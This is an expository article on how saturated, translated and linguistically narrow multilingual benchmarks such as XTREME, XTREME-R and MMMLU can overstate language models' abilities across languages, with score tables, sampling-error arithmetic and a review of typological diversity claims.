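# How saturated and linguistically narrow multilingual benchmarks can overstate what language models do across languages

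## What multilingual benchmarks are meant to measure

A multilingual benchmark is a set of test items in several languages and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use it to measure how well a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, works outside English. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers commonly take a high score as evidence that the model can do in Turkish or Swahili whatever it can do in English.

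People need such evidence because digital text is spread so unevenly across languages. In *XTREME*, Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020) put the number of languages at about 6,900 and used the size of each language's Wikipedia as a rough measure of how much text exists in it. English had 5.98 million articles, Turkish 340,000, Swahili 50,000 and Yoruba 30,000. Many languages also lack labelled data, which are examples that people have marked with the right answer. A low-resource language is one with little digital text or little labelled data for training and testing.

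*XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) describes a practical problem. A company whose product has to handle many languages can hardly label data in all of them, so it trains a model mostly in one and needs it to work in the rest. The company is hoping for cross-lingual transfer, in which a model learns an ability or fact mainly in one language and uses it in another. The source language is the one the ability supposedly comes from, usually English, and the target language is the one in which researchers test it. For example, a model that learns from English examples to spot contradictions has transferred the skill if it can also spot them in Urdu without any labelled Urdu examples.

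### XTREME

Before 2020, researchers often tested cross-lingual transfer on a few separate tasks and on similar languages. XTREME, from Carnegie Mellon University, DeepMind and Google Research, combined nine existing datasets covering 40 languages with a public leaderboard.

The tasks are of four types. In sentence classification, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) or whether two sentences are paraphrases (PAWS-X). In structured prediction, it labels the words of a sentence by part of speech or as names of people, places and organisations. In question answering (XQuAD, MLQA and TyDiQA-GoldP), it finds the part of a Wikipedia paragraph that answers a question. In retrieval (BUCC and Tatoeba), it finds a sentence's translation among many candidates. Hu and colleagues wanted this mixture because a model can pass a single task by a shortcut, such as matching keywords,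 which was enough on one older document-classification set.

Each XNLI item is a very short pair of sentences, labeled by how the second relates to the first. The English pair "You don't have to stay there" and "You can leave" is labeled entailment because the second sentence follows from the first. In a Russian pair, the first sentence means that we have been doing this for 85 years and the second that we have only just started, so the label is contradiction. If neither relation holds, the label is neutral.

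Question answering demands more reading. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019), which introduced XQuAD, prints a paragraph on where a steam engine gets its heat, which mentions that the closed space where the fuel burns has several names. The English question asks for a name other than "firebox", and the marked answer is "combustion chamber". The Spanish version asks for a name other than *cámara de combustión*, but the marked answer is still *cámara de combustión*. A model that understood the Spanish would answer *chimenea*, the paragraph's other name for the space, and be marked wrong.

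For most of the tasks, researchers start with a model already trained on unlabelled text in about a hundred languages. They fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on labelled examples of one task, using only English examples (392,702 sentence pairs for XNLI). They then run it on the test sets in the other languages with no further training. XTREME calls this zero-shot transfer. For retrieval, Hu and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning. They conceded that English is not generally the best source language for every target, but chose it because many tasks have training data only in English and because one training run then serves all the target languages.

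The transfer gap is a model's accuracy in the source language minus its accuracy in a target language, so a gap of zero would mean perfect transfer. mBERT is a multilingual model that Google trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. On XNLI, where blind guessing would give about 33%, it scored 80.8% in English, 73.5% in Spanish and 49.7% in Swahili. It averaged 64.3% over the 14 languages other than English, so its average transfer gap was 16.5 points. Hu and colleagues warned that the gap is only a rough measure for tasks whose test sets differ from language to language, because a harder Finnish test would look like worse transfer into Finnish.

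The leaderboard combines all these results into one score. The published figures are consistent with averaging each task over its languages, English included, and then taking the unweighted mean of the nine task scores. Question answering has two measures, exact match and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and this calculation uses the midpoint between them. mBERT scores 59.8. XLM-R Large, a bigger model trained on far more text, scores 68.2, the highest of the zero-shot baselines.

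The benchmark covers forty languages in total, but only the name-labelling task includes all of them. PAWS-X and MLQA cover seven each and BUCC five, and none of the three question-answering tasks includes Yoruba, Burmese, Javanese, Kazakh or Tagalog. To compare more languages, Hu and colleagues also machine-translated the English XNLI and XQuAD questions into the remaining languages, but they used these "pseudo" test sets only for analysis and excluded the results from the headline average.

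### XTREME-R, and where the test questions come from

Scores on XTREME rose quickly, and within about a year many of the same researchers produced a harder version, *XTREME-R* (Ruder, Constant and colleagues, 2021). It dropped PAWS-X and BUCC, added three tasks, and brought the number of languages to 50 with additions such as Wolof, Cusco Quechua and Haitian Creole. Its ten tasks cover between 7 and 47 languages each. It also includes diagnostic tests built from templates, so that leaderboard users can see more than a single average.

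| Task | What the model has to do | Languages | Origin of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 15 | Translated |
| XCOPA | Choose which of two sentences follows causally from a third | 11 | Translated |
| UD-POS | Label each word's part of speech | 37 | Independently annotated |
| WikiANN-NER | Mark the names of people, places and organisations | 47 | Independently annotated |
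| XQuAD | Find the answer to a question in a paragraph | 11 | Translated |
| MLQA | Find the answer to a question in a paragraph | 7 | Translated |
| TyDiQA-GoldP | Find the answer to a question in a paragraph | 9 | Independently annotated |
| Tatoeba | Find a sentence's translation | 38 | Translated |
| Mewsli-X | Match a name in a news story to a description of the right person or thing | 11 | Independently annotated |
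| LAReQA | Rank correct answers in 11 languages above all wrong ones | 11 | Translated |

A translated test set has questions translated from another language, usually English, while a native test set has questions originally written in the language being tested. A parallel test set has the same questions in every language, so researchers can compare scores item by item. Researchers usually create parallel sets by translation, as they did for XNLI and XQuAD.

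Of the four independently annotated tasks, TyDiQA-GoldP comes closest to a test written originally in each language. People wrote its questions without first seeing the answers, so the questions share far fewer words with the passages than XQuAD's do. "Independently annotated" fits WikiANN and Mewsli less well, because automatic procedures produced WikiANN's name labels from Wikipedia and extracted Mewsli's items. MLQA is only partly translated, since its questions are translations but its passages are sentences from each language's own Wikipedia.

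Conneau and colleagues pointed out that translation keeps the material as similar as possible across languages, whereas separate teams of writers might interpret the instructions slightly differently. It also let them use one experienced pool of English-language workers. To check whether translation preserved the labels, they had two bilingual annotators relabel 100 examples each in English and French without seeing the originals of the translated ones. The annotators recovered the agreed label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. This is reassuring for French, which has many skilled translators, but it is weaker evidence for Swahili or Urdu. Conneau and colleagues also acknowledged that a translated set cannot capture cultural differences between speakers.

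### From fine-tuning to prompting

Because large language models take in and return text, researchers no longer have to fine-tune a model on the task. They can write the test item into a prompt and read the reply. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) includes typical prompt templates. The one for XQuAD has an English instruction to copy the exact answer from the passage, and the one for a multiple-choice set has an instruction to give only the number of the correct option.

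The meaning of "zero-shot" also changed. In XTREME, it means that the model is trained on no labelled examples in the target language, after training on perhaps hundreds of thousands in English. In prompting, it means that the prompt contains no solved examples in any language, while "five-shot" means that it contains five.

With prompting came a new set of standard tests, and translation from English produced nearly all of them:

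- MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems that translators put into ten languages by hand, as *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) describes.
- Belebele, by Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The BELEBELE Benchmark*, has 900 multiple-choice reading questions in 122 language variants, all parallel.
- MMMLU is OpenAI's version of MMLU, a much-used English exam in 57 subjects, which professional translators put into 14 languages, according to Makaryan (2024), in *Testing AI Performance in Multiple Languages*.
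- MMLU-ProX, by Xuan, Yang and colleagues, in *MMLU-ProX*, has 11,829 identical questions in each of 29 languages, again built on an English benchmark.

The approach is still spreading. *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026) reports that the European Commission's translation department and university translation programmes are jointly adapting MMLU to 11 European languages.

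Bandarkar and colleagues tested both generations of model on the same questions. XLM-R, fine-tuned on English examples, scored 76.2% in English and averaged 53.8% in the other variants. Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, saw five English examples in its prompt and scored 90.9% in English but averaged only 47.7% in the other variants. Guessing would score 25%. Llama 2 was much better than XLM-R in English but worse on average in the other variants, a comparison that is possible only because the test items are parallel across languages.

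It is harder to tell with a prompted model, however, whether a skill transferred from one language to another. In the XTREME procedure, the unlabelled text is multilingual, but researchers know that the task-specific labels are in English because they supply them. Nobody outside the developer knows whether a prompted model learned to do school mathematics in Spanish by carrying the skill over from English or by training on many Spanish exercises. Transfer is a reasonable guess for Llama 2, because a published breakdown puts 89.7% of its training text in English and 1.9% in 26 other identified languages. OpenAI had disclosed very little about GPT-3.5, which Bandarkar and colleagues also tested. Yet the documentation of EvalScope, a software tool for running benchmarks, lists "cross-lingual knowledge transfer" among the things MMMLU tests.

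### From a score to a claim about languages

OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's tests, reported scores on MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, and called the model's language understanding "generally on par" with that of existing models, according to MultiLingual's *GPT-5*. *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, published by the translation-industry news service Slator, called the test a good indicator of whether a model can understand a language and write accurate text in it. But the model answers each MMMLU question with a single letter, so its Yoruba score doesn't measure whether it can write Yoruba.

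The benchmarks' builders were more careful. Hu and colleagues called XTREME "a glimpse" of a model's ability to generalise across languages. Ruder and colleagues worried that outsiders would see a superhuman score and conclude that a model had "solved language".

The concern is that people will see a model's high average score on a benchmark and infer that it has the ability the items are meant to test in each of the languages included. They may then infer that it has this ability across languages in general, on the assumption that what it learned in English carries over.

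A benchmark score is evidence of ability only if the items measure that ability. The items may be too easy. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models or shows progress. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that MGSM was saturated, with four of six models scoring between 87% and 89%. A model may also get an item right for the wrong reason. Translated text often has distinctive wording, called translationese, that can give away an answer. The question may also have appeared in the model's training data, in English or in translation, which is called contamination. A score can also be too low for reasons unrelated to the model, as the Spanish steam-engine question shows.

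Even a question without errors may test the wrong thing. A question about American law still tests knowledge of American law when it is translated into Bengali, and a correct answer may be weak evidence of how well the model would handle the questions Bengali speakers actually ask. *Global MMLU*, a study of MMLU in 42 languages, found that model rankings changed when only the questions marked as culturally sensitive were scored.

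Benchmark results support conclusions about languages in general only if the tested languages represent the rest, and even Belebele's 122 language variants cover just 115 distinct languages out of some 6,900. The choice of languages within a benchmark also matters. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* reported surprisingly strong results in Swahili and Bengali for PaLM, a very large Google model, although each language made up less than 0.01% of its training text. Three years later, *Best-of-L* (2025) used much smaller models and left Swahili, Bengali and Telugu out of its MGSM experiments because such models do badly in them. Including and excluding these languages were both reasonable decisions for the papers' purposes, but an average over the remaining eight covers an easier set of languages.

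A model can score well in Swahili because it transfers what it learned in English, because it was trained on plenty of Swahili, or because it is so strong overall that its Swahili score is high despite a large drop from English. The score alone does not distinguish between these explanations, and someone who wants to predict how the model will do in Wolof, which has about 2,000 Wikipedia articles, needs to know which one applies.

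## Why the XTREME tasks ran out of difficulty

When XTREME appeared in March 2020, its best baseline, XLM-R Large, scored 68.2, about 25 points below the estimated human score. When Ruder and colleagues reviewed the leaderboard in April 2021, the best score was 81.4, less than 12 points below the human estimate. They reported that the average score had risen from 55.8 to 81.4 and the retrieval score from 47.7 to 92.7, but judged that question answering and word labelling had improved only slightly.

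The two starting figures come from different models. On the leaderboard, which Google Research hosts, 55.8 is the average score of XLM, an early multilingual model, while 47.7 is the retrieval score of mBERT, whose average is 59.6. Dividing the gain among the task types requires comparing one model at the start with one at the end. ERNIE-M, a Baidu model from January 2021, was among the leaders when Ruder and colleagues did their review, and the leaderboard gives its scores for every type of task.

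| Model | Average | Sentence classification | Word labelling | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 59.6 | 73.7 | 66.3 | 53.8 | 47.7 |
| XLM-R Large | 68.2 | 82.8 | 69.0 | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| ERNIE-M (January 2021) | 80.9 | 87.9 | 75.6 | 72.3 | 91.9 |
| VECO 2.0 (March 2023) | 85.8 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 94.9 |
| Human estimate | 93.3 | 95.1 | 97.0 | 87.8 | none |

The average rose by 21.3 points from mBERT to ERNIE-M. Retrieval makes up two of the nine tasks, so its rise of 44.2 points contributed 9.8 of the 21.3, or 46%. Measured from XLM-R instead, it contributed 6.7 of 12.7 points, or 53%. "Only slightly" somewhat understates the improvement on the other tasks, though. Question answering gained 10 points over XLM-R and word labelling gained 6.6, which are small only in comparison with retrieval.

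The comparison with humans also needs adjusting. Hu and colleagues had no human score for retrieval, because a person would take too long to find one translation among so many sentences. The human figure of 93.3 matches the plain mean of the other three task types, whereas a model's average includes retrieval, which improved most. On the mean of those three task types, XLM-R trails humans by 21.9 points and ERNIE-M by 14.7. That gap shrank by a third, while the gap in the published averages halved.

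In early 2021, retrieval was nearly saturated and sentence classification was getting close. The leading models still scored about 15 points below the human estimate on question answering and about 21 points below it on word labelling, so XTREME as a whole was not solved. Even on retrieval, they did badly in a few low-resource languages.

### How training came to resemble the retrieval test

A model like mBERT turns a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Tatoeba, one of the two retrieval tasks, researchers compute the vectors of a sentence in, for example, Finnish and of up to 1,000 English sentences. The model gets the item right if the English sentence whose vector is most similar to the Finnish one is the translation.

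Hu and colleagues ran this test on pre-trained models without further training. In pre-training, the models had learned to fill in masked words from the words around them. That task doesn't require a model to represent a whole sentence as a single vector, or to produce the same vector for a sentence and its translation. mBERT found the right translation in Tatoeba 38.7% of the time, and XLM-R 57.3%.

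Later developers added parallel text, which pairs sentences with their translations. They showed the model both sentences together, with words masked in each, and trained it to fill the gaps. To restore a missing Chinese word, the model can use the matching English word, so it does better if it represents the two in similar ways. Retrieval tests for this similarity. Ruder and colleagues attributed the strong retrieval scores of ERNIE-M and VECO, a model from Alibaba, to parallel text and to training exercises built around it. They judged that parallel text did little for the other tasks.

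In *VECO*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2020) continued training XLM-R on ordinary text and 6.4 billion sentence pairs in 50 languages, then fine-tuned it on English examples only, as XTREME prescribes. The average XTREME score rose from 68.1 to 73.1. About four of those five points came from the two retrieval tasks, with BUCC rising from 66.0 to 85.0 and Tatoeba from 57.3 to 75.1. XNLI rose only from 79.2 to 79.9, and MLQA from 71.6 to 71.7.

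Parallel text does help in other settings. When Luo and colleagues trained small models from scratch, adding it raised an XLM-type model's XNLI score from 59.8 to 64.5 and a small VECO's from 60.6 to 67.7. XLM-R may have already gained most of that benefit from its much larger supply of web text. Contamination is another possible explanation for part of the BUCC gain, because VECO's sentence pairs included text from Wikipedia and news commentary, and BUCC draws on Wikipedia and news.

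Some of the rise in retrieval scores came without training on translations. In June 2020 a team at New York University entered X-STILTs, which is XLM-R with an extra round of fine-tuning on English data from related tasks. It scored 76.5 on retrieval, against XLM-R's 61.6. Ruder and colleagues also fine-tuned XLM-R on English question answering before testing it on Tatoeba. It scored 77.3%, 20 points more than without that step, although their version of the task covered 38 languages instead of 33. mBERT gained less, going from 38.7% to 43.3%. Retrieval was hard in 2020 in good part because researchers were taking sentence vectors from models that nobody had trained to produce them. Scores rose sharply once developers fixed that, so not all of the rise reflects better transfer between languages.

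The small pool of candidates made a high score easier to reach. A model doing Tatoeba has to rank the right sentence ahead of at most 999 others, many of them on unrelated topics. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that each wrong candidate has the same small, independent chance of beating the right one. The best version of VECO succeeded 91.1% of the time among 1,000 candidates, so it would succeed about 30% of the time among 13,000 and almost never among a million. The actual drop would be smaller, because some sentences are easy in any pool and real errors are therefore less evenly spread.

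### Training on machine-translated examples

The leading entries also stopped being zero-shot in XTREME's original sense. By 2021, developers of most of the top systems fine-tuned their models on the English training sets together with machine translations of them into the target languages. A model tested on Urdu XNLI may therefore have already been trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled sentence pairs machine-translated into Urdu.

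Translating training data for word labelling takes an extra step, because translation changes the word order and the English labels no longer line up. Luo and colleagues used a model trained on English to label the translated sentences, then used its output as training data.

Their results separate the effects fairly well:

- XLM-R, fine-tuned on English only, averaged 68.1.
- VECO, with its additional pre-training, averaged 73.1 after the same English-only fine-tuning.
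- Adding the translated examples brought VECO to 77.2.
- Showing it each English example side by side with its translation brought it to 81.0.

Fine-tuning on translated examples also raised XLM-R's score from 68.1 to 74.4, with no change to its pre-training. The gains went well beyond retrieval. VECO, which scored 81.0, beat the XLM-R fine-tuned only on English by about 7 points in part-of-speech labelling and by 14 points on the question-answering task TyDiQA-GoldP.

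This method does improve results, which helps a company that needs a working product in Urdu, but it changes what the score measures. The model that scored 68.1 had learned a task from English examples and applied it in other languages, whereas a translation system had done much of that transfer beforehand for the model that scored 81.0. Hu and colleagues had already seen the effect with mBERT, whose transfer gap, averaged over five tasks, narrowed from 21.1 to 16.1 points when they trained it on translated examples. Reading the leaderboard as a history of cross-lingual transfer therefore means comparing two different procedures.

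The method also works only for languages that a translation system handles well. Ruder and colleagues' in-house system, for example, could not translate the training data for one of their new tasks into Quechua.

### The tasks that XTREME-R dropped and added

Ruder and colleagues removed PAWS-X and BUCC because recent models had left little room for improvement and because both covered a small and not very diverse set of languages. The best version of VECO scored 92.8% on PAWS-X, where the human estimate is 97.5%, and 92.6 on BUCC.

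PAWS-X covers English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and BUCC pairs English with German, French, Russian and Chinese. Korean has the smallest Wikipedia of these languages, with 470,000 articles, about sixteen times as many as Yoruba has. Having so much text in every language helps explain why scores approached the maximum so quickly. For most XTREME tasks, Hu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between mBERT's score in a language and the number of Wikipedia articles in it. A task restricted to languages with plenty of text tests a model where it is strongest. In 2020, the transfer gap was already smallest in sentence classification, and Hu and colleagues suggested that those tasks might have less room for improvement.

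Three tasks replaced them. One was XCOPA, which tests causal reasoning. The best score on its English original was 94.8%, but the best on XCOPA itself was only around 70%, where guessing gives 50%. XLM-R scored 78.0% in Chinese and 52.8% in Quechua, barely above chance.

The two new retrieval tasks, LAReQA and Mewsli-X, have much larger candidate pools that mix languages. In the older tasks, a French sentence was matched only against English ones, so a model could not wrongly pick another French sentence. In LAReQA, each question has eleven correct answers, one per language, among 13,014 candidate sentences. In Mewsli-X, a model has to match a name in a news story to the right description among a million descriptions in 50 languages.

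Mixing the languages exposed a weakness that the older tasks could not show. A model can be good at finding translations among English sentences and still prefer a wrong answer in the language of the question to a right one in another language. Ruder and colleagues scored retrieval from 0 to 100, with more credit for correct answers near the top of the first twenty results. On Mewsli-X, XLM-R scored 83.6 when the story and the description were in the same language and 35.5 when they were not. Its corresponding scores on LAReQA were 57.1 and 28.7.

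The new benchmark was not much harder overall, partly because the fine-tuning step had made Tatoeba much easier. XLM-R averaged 65.3 on it, against 68.2 on XTREME. The template tests that came with it were more revealing. A typical one states that Ben is smaller than Frank and asks who is less small. XLM-R, fine-tuned on English question answering, failed 24% of these tests in English, 52% on average over 50 languages, and more than 97% in Quechua, Haitian Creole, Hausa, Yoruba and Wolof. In Thai it failed 85%, although it scored a respectable 75.4 on XQuAD, an ordinary question-answering test, in the same language.

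The model lost credit on some questions it had understood. When asked in Afrikaans what a candle was made of, it copied out the colour along with the material, and the answer was marked wrong. But strict marking can hardly explain the gap between the model's results in English and Wolof. XTREME did not include Wolof, so XLM-R's average of 68.2 on the benchmark did not reflect this gap.

### The last years of the leaderboard

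Progress on XTREME slowed after its first year. In October 2020, less than seven months after the benchmark came out, Microsoft announced T-ULRv2, which had beaten the previous best model by 3.5 points. The leaderboard lists it at 80.7, 12.5 points above XLM-R. A successor to T-ULRv2 with 2.2 billion parameters led the second-placed model by 1.7 points, according to MultiLingual's *Microsoft Turing Model Tops NLP Leaderboard*. The last entry, Alibaba's VECO 2.0, took first place in March 2023 with 85.8, 0.3 points ahead of the next model. It scored only 5.1 points more than T-ULRv2 had almost two and a half years earlier.

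Progress on word labelling slowed before the tasks were saturated. VECO 2.0 scored 84.6, while the human estimate was 97.0. The models lacked knowledge that English training examples could not give them. Hu and colleagues had shown in 2020 that even mBERT could do far better on these tasks with training examples in the target language. Its part-of-speech score rose from 71.5 to 89.8, and its score for labelling names rose from 62.2 to 88.3. A thousand examples per language were enough to reach 87.6 on parts of speech.

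Word order seems to be a large part of the reason. Hu and colleagues found that mBERT correctly labelled 50.6% of three-tag part-of-speech sequences in the other languages when the same sequence also occurred in the English training data, but only 12.1% when it did not. English examples teach English sentence patterns, so a bigger model trained on the same examples still has to infer the patterns that English lacks.

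As of October 2025, no chatbot-style language model had joined the leaderboard. The format suits them badly because retrieval tasks need a vector for each sentence, and chatbots return text. mT5, a Google model with 13 billion parameters, scored 89.8 in sentence classification, better than ERNIE-M, but its average of 40.9 puts it near the bottom, apparently because the tasks it did not attempt count as zero. That result would not have encouraged others to submit. Developers of large models turned to translated exams instead.

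### Scores on translated exams

MMMLU is one of the translated exams that developers now report most often. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro compares four of the leading models of that time, in a table that Kellogg (2025) transcribed in *Bluesky Thread* when it leaked. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.8% on MMMLU, GPT-5.1 91.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 89.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 89.1%, a range of 2.7 points.

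The same four models were much further apart on harder tests. Their scores ranged from 13.7% to 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. On a set of contest mathematics problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored 23.4% and the others all scored below 2%. Models with clearly different abilities can therefore get nearly the same score on MMMLU. Their multilingual abilities may not differ as widely, because the harder tests measure other things, mostly in English.

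Scores also crowd together on questions that were not translated. Global PIQA tests everyday physical common sense in more than 100 languages, and speakers of those languages wrote it without translating from English. The four models scored between 90.1% and 93.4% on it.

Whether a test is saturated depends on which models are being tested. Google's Gemma 4 models, which are small enough to run on personal machines, scored from 67.4% to 88.4% on MMMLU in 2026, with larger models scoring higher, so the test is still useful for choosing among them. But it did little to separate models at the top of the scale. The largest Gemma 4 model scored within 3.4 points of Gemini 3 Pro on MMMLU, but on Humanity's Last Exam it scored 19.5%, about half of Gemini 3 Pro's score.

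Developers have since released stronger models, and translated exams remain in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports multilingual performance on Global MMLU, which is built on the same English exam as MMMLU, and on MILU, a set of exam questions in Indian languages. It also notes that the quality of the model's output varies by language. In a separate section, Anthropic calls the result of a test on running influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the test appears to be saturated. It would be sensible to treat saturated multilingual exams with the same caution.

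### Why a nearly full test says little

A score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. Suppose a model would get a share *p* of all questions of a certain kind right. On a test with *n* of them its score will vary by chance, and the standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

MGSM has 250 problems per language, so the standard error of a score is 2.9 points at 70% accuracy and 0.9 points at 98%. The score falls within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time.

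The standard error shrinks as scores approach 100%, but the room for improvement shrinks faster. A model at 70% has 30 points of room, about ten times the standard error, while a model at 98% has 2 points, little more than twice the standard error. One-point leads are hard to establish at any score. This matters less at 70%, where a clearly better model can lead by 10 or 20 points, than at 98%, where it can lead by at most 2.

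The gap between two models' scores on the same test depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. On a 250-question test, a model that scores 98% makes five errors. If a second model makes two errors, on different questions, it scores 99.2%, and the two models differ on seven questions, of which the second gets five right. Seven tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 45% of the time. Even a model with a perfect score would differ from the first on only five questions, and five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, no model's lead over one at 98% could be statistically significant on a test of this size.

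Longer tests have less sampling error. MMMLU has about 14,000 questions per language, so at 91% accuracy the standard error for a single language is 0.24 points. Averaging over 14 languages reduces the error less than averaging 14 independent tests would, because the questions are the same in each language, and a model that doesn't know a fact in one language often doesn't know it in the others. Even so, the 0.8-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 is larger than chance in the choice of questions would readily explain.

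With so many questions, errors in the answer key become the bigger worry. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and one that is right 97% of the time scores about 92%. To score above 95%, a model has to give some wrong answers that match the key, which may mean that it has seen the test before. A lead of 0.8 points on MMMLU corresponds to roughly 110 questions per language, while an error rate of only 3% in the key would affect about 420. Errors in the English key also carry over into every translation, so comparing results across languages would not reveal them.

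Faulty items are a practical problem, and researchers have had to correct MGSM, for example. On XNLI, the annotators who relabelled a sample for Conneau and colleagues matched the agreed English label only 85% of the time, while Hu and colleagues took a human estimate of 92.8% from the English source data. VECO's best average over the 15 languages is 84.3%, which is close to human performance by the first figure but more than 8 points short by the second. The name-labelling task has no human estimate because an automatic procedure made the labels, and nobody knows how high a model could legitimately score.

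In question answering, the scoring rule lowers the ceiling further. Two sensible readers may choose slightly longer or shorter phrases, so people match the marked answer word for word only 82.3% of the time, according to the estimate used in XTREME.

Ceilings also distort the comparison between languages, which is what multilingual tests are for. When English scores can hardly rise any more, the other languages catch up in points even if the model remains much less reliable in them. Ruder and colleagues' XNLI results for three successively stronger models show this in English and Swahili:

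| Model | English | Swahili | Transfer gap | Swahili errors per English error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 81.7% | 49.3% | 32.4 points | 2.8 |
| XLM-R Large | 88.7% | 71.2% | 17.5 points | 2.5 |
| mT5-XXL | 92.6% | 80.6% | 12.0 points | 2.6 |

The transfer gap fell by almost two thirds, and a Swahili speaker using the newest of the three models would see far fewer errors than before. But that model still made about two and a half times as many errors in Swahili as in English, a ratio similar to mBERT's.

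The same arithmetic can make a gap between languages nearly disappear. If a model's odds of answering correctly are always 2.7 times as high in English as in Swahili, it might score 73% in English and 50% in Swahili on a hard test. On an easier test, the same disadvantage gives 95% and 88%, and on a very easy one, 99.3% and 98.2%. The last two scores look almost equal, but the gap would return to 23 points if the questions were as hard as those on the first test.

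## Which languages are tested and how their scores are averaged

Harder questions do not fix a multilingual benchmark that covers mainly the languages models already handle well. The way researchers choose 40 languages to test determines whether the average score is also evidence about the other 6,860 or so. The average also depends on how much weight each language gets. On one XTREME-R task, XLM-R's average falls from 77 to 65 if one groups the languages by a grammatical feature and gives each group equal weight.

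### Four ways of choosing languages

Linguists faced this problem long before language models existed. In typology, which compares languages by their structure, they try to draw conclusions about human language from a manageable number of languages. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024) compares typologists' methods with common practice in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and tests language models.

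A random sample gives every language the same chance of selection, so its average can be used to estimate the average over all languages with a known margin of error. If a model's scores had a standard deviation of 15 points across languages, the average over 11 randomly drawn languages would have a standard error of 15/√11, or about 4.5 points. A sample that small could still miss whole regions and language families.

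Researchers control the mix of languages in a probability sample, for example by limiting how many come from one family or one part of the world. Related languages inherit many of the same features, so ten Slavic languages are much weaker evidence for a general rule than ten unrelated ones. Typologists use such samples to test rules like "languages that put the object before the verb also put words like 'in' and 'from' after the noun."

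A variety sample contains as many different language structures as possible, including rare ones. This makes it good for finding failures, because it is likely to include unusual grammars on which a method breaks down. But it contains more of the rare types than a random draw would, so its average score is not an estimate for the world's languages. XCOPA, the causal-reasoning test in XTREME-R, uses a variety sample, which Ploeger and colleagues describe as a rare exception in NLP.

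A convenience sample consists of the languages for which data happen to exist. On its own, it supports conclusions only about those languages. Applying its average to other languages requires an argument that they would score about the same, but there is good reason to expect lower scores, because a language without test data usually has little training text as well. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while languages of poorer countries are underrepresented online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Averages from convenience samples therefore tend to be too high.

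NLP papers seldom explain how their authors chose the languages, and Ploeger and colleagues think the choice usually depended on which languages had data available. Ruder and colleagues acknowledged that XTREME-R has few languages from Africa and the Americas because labelled datasets for them were lacking. Of its 50 languages, 22 are Indo-European and only three (Swahili, Yoruba and Wolof) are Niger-Congo.

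### What researchers call "typologically diverse"

Many papers describe their chosen languages as typologically diverse, meaning that the languages differ widely in features such as word order and inflection. This description suggests that the results will carry over to untested languages. To examine such claims, Ploeger and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of about 153,000 papers from NLP and AI conferences up to 2023. They found 194 papers that might claim typological diversity, of which 110 did.

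Four of the 110 papers never name their languages. The rest used a median of 11 languages, and the middle half used between 8 and 18. Together they covered 315, but 160 of those appeared in only one paper. English appeared in 63 papers, German in 60, Russian in 58 and Finnish in 57. No language of the Americas appeared in more than ten.

The papers had no common definition of diversity, and one applied the term to English, French and Spanish. Many gave no reason for calling their languages diverse. Some counted language families, and others listed grammatical features. One team chose more systematically, grouping languages by their features in two databases and then picking from the groups that were furthest apart. More often, researchers described how diverse their languages were only after choosing them.

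Loose claims of diversity can spread because 38 of the papers introduced datasets, and later users can repeat the description when they use the data. The survey covered only papers that claim diversity in the title or abstract, so it missed claims made only in the body. Papers that make no claim of diversity may well use narrower sets of languages.

### Two measures of diversity

Ploeger and colleagues proposed two ways to put a number on the diversity of a sample. The mean pairwise syntactic distance uses URIEL, a database that describes each language's sentence structure as a list of numbers. A companion tool turns any two of these lists into a distance *d*. Danish and Norwegian are 0.22 apart, Danish and Spanish 0.59, and Danish and Japanese 0.69. For a sample of *n* languages, the measure is the average distance over all pairs:

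2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ *d*(*i*, *j*)

Adding a language can lower a sample's mean pairwise distance. For Danish and Japanese alone, the mean is 0.69. Norwegian is 0.22 from Danish, so if it is as far from Japanese as Danish is, adding it lowers the mean to (0.69 + 0.69 + 0.22)/3, or 0.53.

Across the surveyed papers, the syntactic measure averaged 0.64, while the corresponding measure of ancestry averaged 0.94 and varied less. Almost every sample therefore looked diverse by ancestry, including samples of languages with fairly similar grammar. This is a reason not to use the number of language families as a measure of structural diversity.

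The other measure, feature value inclusion, uses Grambank, a database of grammatical questions such as whether a language has definite or specific articles. It gives the share of these features for which the sample includes every possible answer. A sample covers the article question only if it has at least one language with such articles and one without. (The formula in the paper's appendix gives partial credit for covering some of the answers. But by that formula a single well-described language would already score about 0.5, and the paper reports 0.39 for a set of two languages, so the published values seem to follow the stricter rule.)

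| Dataset | Languages | Mean syntactic distance | Grambank inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 10 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| TyDiQA | 11 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| MasakhaPOS (African languages) | 20 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| MKQA | 25 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| XTREME-R | 50 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| A 2020 test of word inflection | 90 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

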